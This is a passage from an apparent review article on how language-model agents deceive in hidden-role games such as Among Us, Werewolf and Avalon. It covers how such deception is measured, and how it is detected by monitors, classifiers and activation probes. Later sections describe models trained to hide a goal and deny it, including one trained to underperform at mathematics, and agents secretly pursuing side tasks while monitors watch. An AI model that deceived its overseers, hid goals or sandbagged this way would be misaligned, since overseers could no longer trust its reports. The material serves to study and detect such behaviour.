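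In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6, and the good team had cornered the Demon, Jules. One of Jules's teammates, who could become the new Demon if Jules died, joined the calls for the execution but proposed that the group execute Harper next if Jules's death didn't end the game. Harper was a good player who had the Saint role in this game, and evil wins immediately if the Saint is executed. Harper was so sure that Jules was the Demon that it accepted the deal. Jules then used its last words to remind the group of the agreement.

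Both schemes took several days and changed with what the opponents believed. They also required teammates who understood the plan, which may be easier when all of them are copies of one model. Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Patel also notes that current models are still limited in long-range strategy.

### Weak play in Secret Hitler

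A study from the same year, using the board game Secret Hitler, reached a far less favorable conclusion. In the game, three liberals play against a fascist and a player secretly designated Hitler. Each round, the players elect a two-person government, which draws policy cards in secret and enacts one. The liberals win with five liberal policies or by killing Hitler. The fascists win with six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in force. Because the draw is random, a fascist who enacts a fascist policy can always claim to have had no choice.

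Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, placed one language agent at a table with four simple programs, and compared its win rates with those of experienced people playing one another online:

| Player | As liberal | As fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
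| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| Human players | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The agents did very well as Hitler, but this role requires little active deception. Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable liberal at the table until the others elect him, and models already tend to be agreeable. Ordinary fascists have to manipulate the other players, and four of the five models did worse than people in that role.

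After every round, Bauer also had another model guess the role of each fascist and each Hitler from its messages and moves. The deceivers became worse at hiding their roles as the rounds passed. Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B, which reason at length before answering, hid their roles less well than Llama 3.3 70B, and some of their reasoning leaked into the public chat. Bauer concluded that models are still ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns.

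The age of the models explains part of the contrast with Clocktower. Bauer tested open models of 12 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2025, and Patel's ratings suggest that a few months can matter a lot. In Bauer's table, the two reasoning models did best as fascists. But newer models also lose as deceivers in some games. In *QUACK* (2026), where "ducks" hide among "geese", Claude Opus 4.7 won only 13.3% of its games as a duck and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32.2%. The geese won at least 63.3% of games in every setting tested, so either the rules favour them or these models are better at detection than deception in this game.

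The opponents probably mattered too. Bauer's programs updated a score for each player based on observed actions, such as the policies the player enacted. A language model wrote their chat messages, but the programs ignored the conversation when deciding how to act, so lies told in chat could not influence them. An agent playing fascist also had a program as its partner, and the two could hardly have devised a plan like Alex's.

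The prompts also affected the results. By default, Bauer's agents wrote out their reasoning before each action and kept notes between rounds. Without either feature, Llama 3.3 70B won 55.2% of its games as a fascist, close to the human rate. Its win rate was 19.6 points lower with both features and 23.3 points lower with written reasoning alone. Most of this model's shortfall from the human rate as a fascist therefore came from the set-up.

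A study of Werewolf, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, found a similarly large effect in the other direction. When the harness kept an explicit record of who was likely to hold which role, the good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 matched pairs of games. The reason is unclear, because giving the record only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving it only to the good side did.

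The two studies also make different comparisons. Patel's ratings compare models with one another, while Bauer compares older models with skilled people and finds that the models fall short. Both results can be true, because a 92% chance of beating Opus 4.6 does not show how Astra would fare against skilled people. To separate the effect of newer models from that of the rules and opponents, researchers would have to run current models in Secret Hitler against opponents who listen.

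### The order of speaking

Rules about who speaks when can help or hurt the deceivers even if the model stays the same. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analysed 7,416 games of Mafia with 8 to 100 players, nearly all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In some games, all players wrote their daily statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. In others they spoke in turn, and in a third set they voted without speaking.

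Huang and Xiao compared each group with one that votes at random. A random vote falls on a mafia member with a probability equal to the mafia's share of the living players. They added a number, θ, to the log-odds of that probability and chose the θ that best fit the group's votes. A positive θ means that the town finds the mafia more often than chance would, and a negative θ means that the mafia steer votes away from themselves.

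With 46 players, five of them mafia, simultaneous statements raised θ by 0.62 compared with silence. If a group would otherwise vote at random, that rise would increase the chance that the first vote hits a mafia member from 10.9% to 18.5%. The advantage accumulates over many votes, and the town won 70% of games with simultaneous statements, compared with 29% in silence. Simultaneous statements beat silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size that Huang and Xiao compared.

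Speaking in turn lost most of this benefit and was clearly better than silence in only three of the nine combinations. One reason is that mafia members can hear what others say before they lie. In the first games, when players spoke simultaneously, 91% of citizens' statements opened with a plain "I am a citizen", but only 30% of the mafia's did. The missing sentence gave the mafia away, and the first vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected by chance. When players spoke in turn, mafia members made this claim 2% of the time if they had heard no one else make it, and 39% of the time after hearing three such claims.

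Turn-taking also drew attention to whoever spoke first. Later speakers named that player in 49% of their statements, and the group voted that player out 1.66 times as often as it would have if speaking position made no difference. That player was usually a citizen. Landslides, in which at least three quarters of the votes fell on one player, were about equally common whether players spoke in turn or wrote independently. But a landslide was much better evidence that its target was mafia when players had written independently. It hit the mafia 2.53 times as often as chance, compared with 1.08 times when they had spoken in turn.

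Players in Hoodwinked also spoke one after another, and discussion still helped them find the killer. But some of them had seen the murder, while Huang and Xiao's citizens usually had no private evidence to share. Speaking order matters even when a player has evidence. Costa and Vicente found that detectives in Mini-Mafia gained 7.1 percentage points by speaking last.

Huang and Xiao also ran 30 games with a stronger deceiver, giving the mafia Claude Sonnet 5 and leaving the town with Haiku. The town's win rate fell by 22 percentage points, although with so few games the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 42. This fits the pattern in Hoodwinked and Clocktower, where a more capable model does better against the same victims.

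### Memory of past games

In Huang and Xiao's experiments with the game Mafia, experience made agents worse at catching liars. Each agent rewrote a private strategy note after every game and carried it into the next, for up to 60 games. Within two or three games, the rate at which citizens announced that they were citizens fell from 91% to 21%, which removed the best clue to who was lying. Huang and Xiao then tested the accumulated notes on 40 identical deals with 16 players. Groups with no notes won 31 of the 40 games as the town. Groups with notes from the sixtieth game found the mafia less reliably, and the difference was clear for five of the six sets of notes.

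Agents that remember particular opponents may fare differently. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon, most of them with memory. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote observations about one another, which they received in later games. In groups of 5 to 10, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with this memory and 48 of 60 without it. Memory may therefore help honest players, but the difference could be due to chance.

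Memory also produced reputations. In a run of 50 games among the same five agents, Ellawela counted the favourable words each player had received in the first 20. The two players with the best reputations then joined 46% more mission teams than the two with the worst. A deceiver can exploit this. The game deals new roles each time, so a player who was honest in one game is no less likely to be evil in the next, but it keeps the trust it earned. At least one agent, Bob, noticed this and warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

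Evil players can also earn trust within a single game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones. Ellawela saw this in 9 of 12 games with GPT-5.1 set to medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, it appeared in none of the six games in the same experiment, but in 27 of 76 other five-player games. More reasoning seems to make agents more likely to delay sabotage, though 12 games are too few to say by how much.

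## Does winning a deception game show skill at deceiving?

A player in the deceiver's role can win one of these games without deceiving anybody. An impostor in Among Us may kill enough crew members, or outlast the clock, by moving cleverly and saying little. The crew may lose by reasoning badly about honest statements and voting out one of its own. All of these outcomes count as successes in the deceiver's win rate.

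The rules can favor one side enough to decide most games. In *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf, the wolves won 70 of 100 games and the villagers won 10. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, had the same models play Among Us with different numbers of players. One impostor against four crew members won 6.5% of games, while two impostors against four won 54.4%. Luck also matters. Some of Mirakhor's models played only 60 games against copies of themselves, and a model that won 15 of those could have a true win rate from about 14 to 36%.

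Deceivers also win after giving themselves away. *AVCORP* (2026) uses language models to analyse 250 Avalon-type games and try to name the two evil players. Evil won 135 of the games, and the models correctly named both evil players in 133 of those. The models could draw on everything up to the final round, whereas the players had to act earlier, but the winners had still left enough evidence to be identified. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found that deception rarely improved win rates across 1,100 games of Among Us.

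### Asking the players what they believe

Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, measures deception by its effect on the other players' beliefs. It covers 21 models and 8,718 games. In the 1,920 self-play games, a model played against copies of itself. In the other 6,798, called cross-play, one model played the crew and another played the impostors, and each pair also played with the sides reversed.

When a player reports a body or presses the emergency button, all living players meet, speak in three rounds and vote. The harness prompts each player twice, before the first speech and between the last speech and the vote, to state how it intends to vote and the probability that each other player is an impostor. For the 11 open models, Mirakhor also measured suspicion by asking "Is this player the impostor?" and comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

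Mirakhor computes eight measures from these answers and from the game's own record of events:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Mean squared gap between a player's probabilities and the true roles (1 for an impostor, 0 for crew). Detection skill is 1 minus this gap. |
| Deceptive efficacy | Average fall in the crew's suspicion of an impostor over a meeting |
| Social influence | Distance between the other players' average voting intentions before and after a meeting, from 0 to 1 |
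| Belief volatility | The same kind of distance between one player's own suspicions before and after |
| Intra-faction consensus | How far one side's votes concentrate on a single target, from 0 to 1 |
| Alibi grounding | Rooms a player both claimed and visited, divided by all rooms it claimed or visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Combines how widely teammates spread over the map with how far the rooms they claim overlap |
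| Objective viability | Harmonic mean of the share of the game a player survived and its progress, which for an impostor is the share of the crew it killed |

Deceptive efficacy is the measure that bears directly on lying. For an impostor *i*, it is

ΔS_i = (1 / |O_i|) × Σ_j [b_j,before(i) − b_j,after(i)]

O_i is the set of living crew members who answered both times, and b_j(i) is the probability crew member *j* assigns to *i* being an impostor. A positive score means the crew was less suspicious of the impostor after the meeting than before it.

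Suppose Ada is the impostor and has killed Farid. Ada tells the meeting that it was in the Admin room, and Elena replies that it saw Ada near the body. With invented numbers, the crew's suspicion of Ada might change like this:

| Crew member | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dmitri | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Elena | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

Ada's deceptive efficacy is (0.10 − 0.05 − 0.20) / 3 = −0.05. The score is negative even though Ada's lie worked on Clara. It also includes the effect of Elena's testimony on Dmitri, because the two rounds of questions span the whole meeting. Mirakhor acknowledges that this limits how precisely the benchmark can attribute a change of belief to one speaker.

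### What the ratings track

To see which skills would raise a model's place on a leaderboard, Mirakhor rated the 20 cross-play models separately in each role, using the log-odds of their win rates. Crew ratings correlated strongly with skill at detecting impostors (r = 0.81) and with consensus in voting (r = 0.83).

Impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.42), so the true correlation could be zero. Their correlation with objective viability, which Mirakhor treats as survival, was 0.47. Two more elaborate rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, gave similar results for impostors. Role also mattered more than model in most pairings. In 26 of 37, the crew won more often whichever model played it.

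In self-play, every model had negative deceptive efficacy, from −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B to −0.005 for a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1. Between the smallest open models (3 to 4 billion parameters) and the largest (26 to 70 billion), average detection skill rose from 0.80 to 0.83, while deceptive efficacy fell from −0.05 to −0.10. Mirakhor concludes that "capacity buys detection, not deception". Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who counted wins in the same game, had concluded nearly the opposite.

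Some of Mirakhor's other numbers weaken this conclusion. The 0.22 comes from pooling four line-ups with very different win rates. Within the individual line-ups, impostor rating correlated with deceptive efficacy at 0.36, 0.07, 0.48 and 0.33, and with survival at 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.43. Survival was clearly the better guide in only one or two of the four. Survival is also a weak alternative to deception as an explanation, because impostors lie mainly to avoid being voted out. If lying helps impostors survive and survival helps them win, survival will usually correlate with winning more closely than lying does.

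In self-play, by contrast, models with better deceptive efficacy won more often as impostors (r = 0.65), although Mirakhor describes the relationship as flat. But impostors in self-play face copies of the same model, so poor detection raises both the impostor's win rate and its efficacy score. Llama 3.2 3B had the worst detection skill and won 60% of its games as impostor. Controlling for detection skill reduces the correlation to only about 0.16, based on the correlations in the thesis. The self-play scores also can't show whether larger models are worse deceivers, because larger impostors faced crews of larger, more perceptive models. Mirakhor does report the same pattern with size in cross-play, where the opponents are different models.

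Detection may be less impressive than Mirakhor suggests by calling it solved. With one impostor, average detection skill was 0.87 or 0.88, better than a player could get by giving everyone the same probability of being an impostor. With two impostors, it was 0.75 against four crew members and 0.78 against five. A player who had learned nothing would score about 0.77 and 0.78 by giving everyone a probability equal to the average share of impostors.

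### Why a good liar can score below zero

Zero is too high a standard for an efficacy score, so a negative score does not necessarily mean failure. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, show that updating correctly on evidence never lowers a person's expected belief in the truth. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove a stronger version and add that this expected belief rises unless the evidence is completely uninformative.

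Suppose Clara thinks there is a 25% chance that Ada is an impostor, and knows that impostors stumble over their alibis 60% of the time and innocent players 40% of the time. If Ada stumbles, Bayes' rule raises Clara's suspicion to

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.33

If Ada doesn't stumble, Clara's suspicion falls to 0.18 by the same calculation. Since Ada is an impostor, Clara's average suspicion after the meeting is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.27, slightly higher than before. The average would stay at 0.25 only if Ada stumbled exactly as often as an innocent player. A perfect deceiver would therefore average zero against a listener like Clara, and a merely good one would average slightly less. A deceiver can have a positive average only against listeners who misjudge the evidence.

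Language models are not ideal listeners, so the theorem cannot fully explain Mirakhor's results, but it does show that an impostor with considerable skill can still get a negative score. A fairer baseline would be a copy of the meeting in which the impostor says nothing of substance. If suspicion rose by 0.15 in that copy and by 0.05 in the original, the impostor's talk would have prevented 0.10 of the rise.

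Deceptive efficacy also doesn't measure what an impostor makes the crew believe about other players, so it excludes framing an innocent player, a central skill in these games. If Ada persuades everyone that Dmitri is probably the killer, the group may vote him out even though suspicion of Ada has risen a little.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured this effect one message at a time. They took 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from 200 games of Werewolf and asked 40 open models, in the position of a villager, what they believed before and after each one, on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). When a wolf directly accused someone, suspicion of the target rose by 0.74 on average and suspicion of the wolf fell by 0.34. For models of at least 30 billion parameters, suspicion of the target still rose by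 0.66, but suspicion of the wolf fell by only 0.08.

These lies seem to work, at least briefly. But a villager might reasonably trust accusers a little more if villagers accuse more often than wolves do. The models also saw their own earlier answer and had to say how far the message had shifted it, which may have encouraged them to report a shift. When the larger models already suspected the wolf, its accusation raised their suspicion of it by 0.47 and slightly lowered their suspicion of the target. A whole meeting gives the crew time to develop such suspicion, which may be one reason why Yang and colleagues found that the liar benefited and Mirakhor did not.

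Another reason may be the harness in AmongUs-X. Impostors in earlier versions of the game often confessed or said nothing useful, so Mirakhor's harness picks a false alibi for the killer, offers three ready-made lies and rejects speeches that give the killer away. When it rejected such speeches, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% when it didn't. But the harness also checks players' claims about their location against its records, and can add "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model delivers and defends a supplied story to listeners who have help checking it. An agent that invented its own plan might do better or worse.

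### Can the stated beliefs be trusted?

All of this depends on the players' answers being meaningful. Mirakhor tested whether they were well calibrated, meaning that if crew members give many players a 70% chance of being impostors, about 70% of those players are impostors. In cross-play, the average gap between probability and actual frequency was only 0.009 for stated probabilities and 0.012 for the Yes/No reading, and Mirakhor concludes that both are faithful.

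The data behind those figures look wrong. Impostors make up at least a fifth of the other players at the start of every game, yet only 2 to 6% of the cross-play predictions concern an impostor. Cross-play games have about 620 predictions each, while self-play games among the open models have 60, but roughly the same number in each concern actual impostors, so nearly all the extra predictions must be about innocent players. With so few impostors in the data, a program that gave everybody a probability of zero would have a gap of only about 0.02 for most models.

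Calibration is much worse in the self-play data, which have a plausible share of impostors (about 29%). The average calibration gap was 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for the Yes/No reading. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but Llama 3.2 3B made the most predictions (10,648) and had a gap of 0.164, while GPT-5.4 Mini made 3,476 and had a gap of 0.017. It seems more likely that some models report their beliefs badly. The two readings of the same belief also correlated at only 0.34. Using the Yes/No reading changed none of the main correlations by more than 0.04, but noise in either reading would tend to hide a real link between deception and winning.

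Even when a player reports its beliefs accurately, it may not vote according to them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimated models' internal beliefs about an opponent in simple repeated games and found that the models did not reliably choose the best move given those beliefs. The letter that labelled an option also affected the choice, though less so when the prompt spelled out the belief. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, agents' actions matched those suggested by the harness's record of likely roles only about 21% of the time, though that record was not the agents' own belief. In AmongUs-X, the strong link between detection skill and crew ratings suggests that stated beliefs have some bearing on votes. Comparing whom each player says it suspects most with whom it votes for would test this directly.

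### Newer models and other ratings

The thesis dates from June 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra, the leader in Patel's Clocktower ratings. The strongest models it tested show little sign of an upward trend in deceptive efficacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged −0.096 in self-play, compared with −0.082 for the cheaper models from the same companies. GPT-5.4 may be an exception. It scored −0.020, the second-best result, and won 37% of its games as impostor, but its crews hardly changed their minds about anyone during meetings. Mirakhor left it out of cross-play because of the cost, so its score against other crews is unknown.

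Newer models may also deceive in ways that deceptive efficacy would miss. Alex, the Clocktower player that arranged its own execution, would score very poorly for the meeting in which it helped its team most. Measuring such a plan requires tracking how much the good players trust Alex's teammate Harper over several days.

Ratings based only on wins can help predict who will win under the same rules, but they do not show how a player won. This limits both the deception ratings of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso and Patel's Clocktower ratings. It matters less in Mini-Mafia, where players have few ways to win except by being believed. To find out how much of a lead like Astra's comes from deception, researchers would have to question the good players throughout a large sample of games and compare their beliefs with and without the evil team's messages.

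## How do agents lie, and what gives them away?

To describe how agents deceive, researchers label statements and actions one at a time, because win rates and belief scores measure only the effect of a deceiver's words. The results depend heavily on the labels. Two studies of Among Us each put more than nine tenths of spoken deception into a single category, but the two categories were opposites.

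### Three ways to label deception

In Milkowski's study of Among Us, all the players ran on Llama 3.2, a model family from 2024. Milkowski sorted their deceptive speech into three categories from communication research. Falsification is a false statement, such as a false claim about which room the player was in. Concealment is leaving out a relevant fact. Equivocation covers only vague statements, since omissions count as concealment.

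*WOLF* had each Werewolf player privately record, after making a statement, whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it relied on omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players then judged the same statement.

Two members of Ahn's team read 48 logs of the team's Minecraft games and listed 23 small deceptive acts, 11 physical and 12 spoken. The physical acts include pretending to do a chore, stalking a victim and not reporting a body. The spoken ones include inventing an alibi and answering an accusation by accusing someone else.

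| | Milkowski | *WOLF* | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Gemini | The players themselves | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Agreement | Two people agreed on 73% of 50 statements, and Gemini agreed with people on 86% | Other players' verdicts matched the speaker's label a little over half the time | 0.79 between two people, 0.71 between people and the model |
| Main counts | Equivocation 91.2%, falsification 2.2%, concealment 0.7%, unclassifiable 6.0% | Of 284 statements labelled deceptive: omission 45%, distortion 27%, misdirection 18%, fabrication 10% | Of 11,183 acts in 192 games, 60% were physical. Of the spoken ones, 92% were falsification, 7% concealment and 1% equivocation |

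The 0.79 is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers, corrects for chance, and reaches 1 when they always agree. Ahn and colleagues call the 0.71 a kappa in one place and a rank correlation in another, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Milkowski's 91.2% probably overstates how much the agents equivocated. The scheme has no category for honest speech, so a vague but harmless remark can easily be classified as equivocation. About 98% of everything said in these games consisted of proposals and requests, such as a suggestion to check a particular room.

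Equivocation also rose with the number of players voted out (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski attributes to social pressure. But games with more votes also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. The labels may not capture deception very well, which also weakens Milkowski's finding that deception rarely improved win rates.

The labels in *WOLF* have a similar problem. Werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), but villagers, who have little reason to lie, called 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%). Villagers seem to have counted ordinary caution as deception. The abstract gives quite different figures, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of turns over 7,320 statements. In the paper's data, omissions drew the most suspicion from other players (61.9%), and fabrications drew less (51.7%) than statements their speakers considered honest (57.1%). *WOLF* nevertheless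 concludes that omissions go unnoticed while fabrications get caught.

The Minecraft study's classification scheme is weighted towards falsification. It counts counter-accusations, by far the most common spoken act (1,610), as falsification, while equivocation covers only two narrow acts, such as conceding a small point to seem reasonable. Half of the impostor set-ups also included a prompt with deceptive tactics and worked examples, and the models were newer than Milkowski's. The contrast between the two studies therefore can't show whether agents prefer vagueness or outright lies.

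### Deception by movement

The most common deceptive act in the Minecraft games was pretending to do a chore, with 2,194 cases. A text log alone would not show whether an impostor was pretending to work or just standing idle, but the model that labelled the acts could read the impostors' private notes on the purpose of each move.

Across the 192 games, impostor wins correlated most with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Invented alibis had a correlation of about zero. This is weak evidence that physical deception helps impostors win more than talk does, because the first two acts can occur only if the impostor kills someone, and killing is how impostors win.

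Faked chores are a better test because they don't directly affect the score. In a comparison of 12 models, the three best impostors faked 12.6 chores per game and the three worst faked 1.9. But within the 192 games, which used only two models, impostors that faked more chores won slightly less often (−0.07). Faking chores may therefore be a habit of capable models rather than the reason they win. Capable models also differ in style: Gemini 3 Flash used a great deal of camouflage and won 71% of its games as impostor, while Kimi K2.5 relied more on spoken falsehoods and won 67%. The planned sacrifice of a teammate, which worked well for Alex in Clocktower, appeared once in the 192 games.

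### Word cues in Chinese Werewolf

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of lying in the wording of 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Special roles also affect wording. A seer talks about inspections and a villager has none to report, though both are on the honest side. The researchers therefore mainly compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, adjusting for the model and the length of the statement.

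Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. They also referred to other players more often and used fewer aggressive words. These differences are small. The one for certainty is about one extra dictionary match per 1,350 words.

Emotional emphasis separated the two roles best, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"). One wolf, for example, called two matching inspection reports *tai qiao*, too much of a coincidence, which was a judgement about evidence rather than an expression of emotion. When Cui and colleagues removed *tai* from the dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 words.

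Three people also rated 392 statements on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing the speakers' roles. They rated wolves higher than villagers on over-explaining their own defence (by 0.42 points), presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and showing emotion (0.19). The raters agreed closely. However, Cui and colleagues had chosen most of these traits because they separated wolves from villagers in an earlier round of ratings by language models, so new games might show smaller differences.

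A single statement is still not very revealing. Five language models, each given two examples from each side, identified the speaker's side 60.8 to 70.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters separated wolves from villagers with 88% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier separated the honest special roles from villagers with 90% accuracy. It had evidently learned how players in different roles talk, which need not involve lying. Its scores may also be inflated, since statements from the same game could appear in both the training and the test data.

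Cui and colleagues then showed that assigning a role in the prompt is enough to change a model's wording. They had six models write a new statement for each of 200 moments when a villager had spoken. The models used more words of certainty when prompted to speak as a wolf imitating a villager than when prompted to speak as a villager. Nobody checked whether any statement in the study was true, so the cues are signs of being a wolf, whether or not the wolf is lying.

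### Training a model to recognise tactics

A detector could also learn from labelled examples of deceptive tactics. *AVCORP* provides 5,000 statements from a simplified version of Avalon with three good and two evil players. It defines 37 tactics by how the speaker treats the facts and what the speaker wants socially. An evil player may, for instance, lie outright or practise "weaponized candor", using the truth to gain an advantage.

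In these scripted games, a program fixed the roles, teams, votes and results, and a language model then wrote nearly all of the discussion to fit an assigned tactic. For each round, another model wrote the reasoning of a good player trying to find the evil pair, including guesses about what each suspect wants others to believe.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 225 of the 250 games and tested it on the other 25. To succeed in a game, it had to name both evil players and nobody else:

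| Detector | Games solved, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B, same prompt, untrained | 12 |

A score of 18 out of 25 games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%, so the order of the top few is weak evidence of which is best. The best version also comes from a single training run. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model matches a much larger one, so it has clearly learned something about these games.

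The detector may have learned the rules of the data set. Of the 37 tactics, 28 belong to only one side, so recognising the tactic is usually enough to identify the role. Live players face no such restriction, and a good deceiver will imitate the other side.

In a test on 20 Avalon games played by people, every trained version identified evil players better than the untrained model across all rounds. The F1 score, which balances missed culprits against false accusations, rose from about 0.45 to between 0.53 and 0.60. But the final verdicts did not reliably improve. The untrained model solved 40% of the games with one prompt and 20% with another, while the trained versions solved between 20% and 47%. The version that had matched Claude Opus 5.5 solved 35%.

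### Reading the model's activations

Every detector so far works from text, which a capable deceiver can control. A probe works from the network itself. As a language model processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. The commonest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

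score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. Researchers train the weights on examples they have labelled as honest or dishonest, without changing the language model itself.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks honest statements above lies.

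In *Telling FIBS*, researchers at FAR.AI trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. About three quarters of these are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Others come from games of Among Us played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's program. To test a new transcript, the researchers add a similar question, fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores for the two answers. This cancels out features of the conversation that would raise both scores equally.

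The main tests involved agents that carried out an ordinary computer task while secretly pursuing a second task from their prompt. On two sets of such tasks, the best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger under a strict limit on false alarms. With a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the guilty steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large model. Even a 1% rate produces many false alarms for an agent that works all day.

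A harder test used denials that read the same whether they were true or false. The researchers took eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared each version's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. The probes reached AUCs of 0.90 or more on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one trained to do badly at mathematics. That version may not have believed it had the goal when asked. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

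A much simpler method did as well on these denials as the most elaborate probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards "No" rather than "Yes". The median AUC over the eight versions was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The probes also did much worse on the smallest model of each family, and they target only statements that the model believes to be false. In the Mafia game with Ada and Boris, they should catch Ada's claim to be a townsperson but not its true remark about Dmitri's quarrel, which did more to get Dmitri voted out. If agents mislead mainly by equivocation, as Milkowski found, even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would miss most of their deception.

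### Perfect scores on small models

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports even better results with a measure that needs no labelled examples. The idea is that a model that knows the truth while saying something else has more going on inside it than a model that is simply wrong. Nyoma arranges the activations for a passage in a table, one row per token, and breaks the table down into independent patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The score, called residual rank, is the share of the total strength left after the top eight:

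residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

Nyoma first trained GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, to answer questions correctly unless the word TRIGGER appeared, in which case it gave a wrong answer. A second copy learned only the wrong answers, so it had no correct answers to hide. The first copy scored 0.165 when it lied and the second scored 0.077, although their answers were the same. But only the lying copy's prompt contained the trigger, and the honest answers, also given without it, scored 0.076. The score depends heavily on prompt length (a table with eight rows or fewer always scores zero), so the extra word may explain the difference.

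The other experiments used ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models told to play a character in a story where a fact is false scored higher when lying than when answering honestly on all 92 facts tested. The same was true for all 35 facts where the models invented their own lie to win a bluffing game. Telling the models to hide the deception did not help them escape detection.

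Nyoma also trained linear probes, which carried over surprisingly well:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about geography | Lies about science and history | 1.00 |
| Lies in English | Lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German | 1.00 |
| One model family | Another model family | 0.93 on average |
| One model family and one way of eliciting lies | A different family and a different way | 0.82 on average |

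Much of this could be explained more simply if the probe was detecting requests for fiction. The lies in the first three tests came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so such a probe would get the same scores in any language. Another of Nyoma's experiments supports this explanation. Adding the supposed deception pattern to an honest model's activations produced no plausible lies in eight attempts. Instead, the model wrote incoherent, story-like text, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury.

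Nyoma tried to rule out prompt length as an explanation by padding the honest prompts with filler. The English probe still worked in the other four languages. But transfer to and from Phi-3, one of the three model families, fell sharply, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether length had been helping the probe or whether the filler disturbed this model.

Perfect detection in a model of 1.5 billion parameters is also hard to reconcile with *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025), which trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on models trained to reason. The paper also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, which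 makes a single universal signature less likely.

### Does a detector learn the lie or the role?

The Mafia example offers a way to separate the two. A detector of lies and a detector of roles would give different answers for some of these statements:

| Statement | Would a lie detector flag it? | Would a role detector flag it? |
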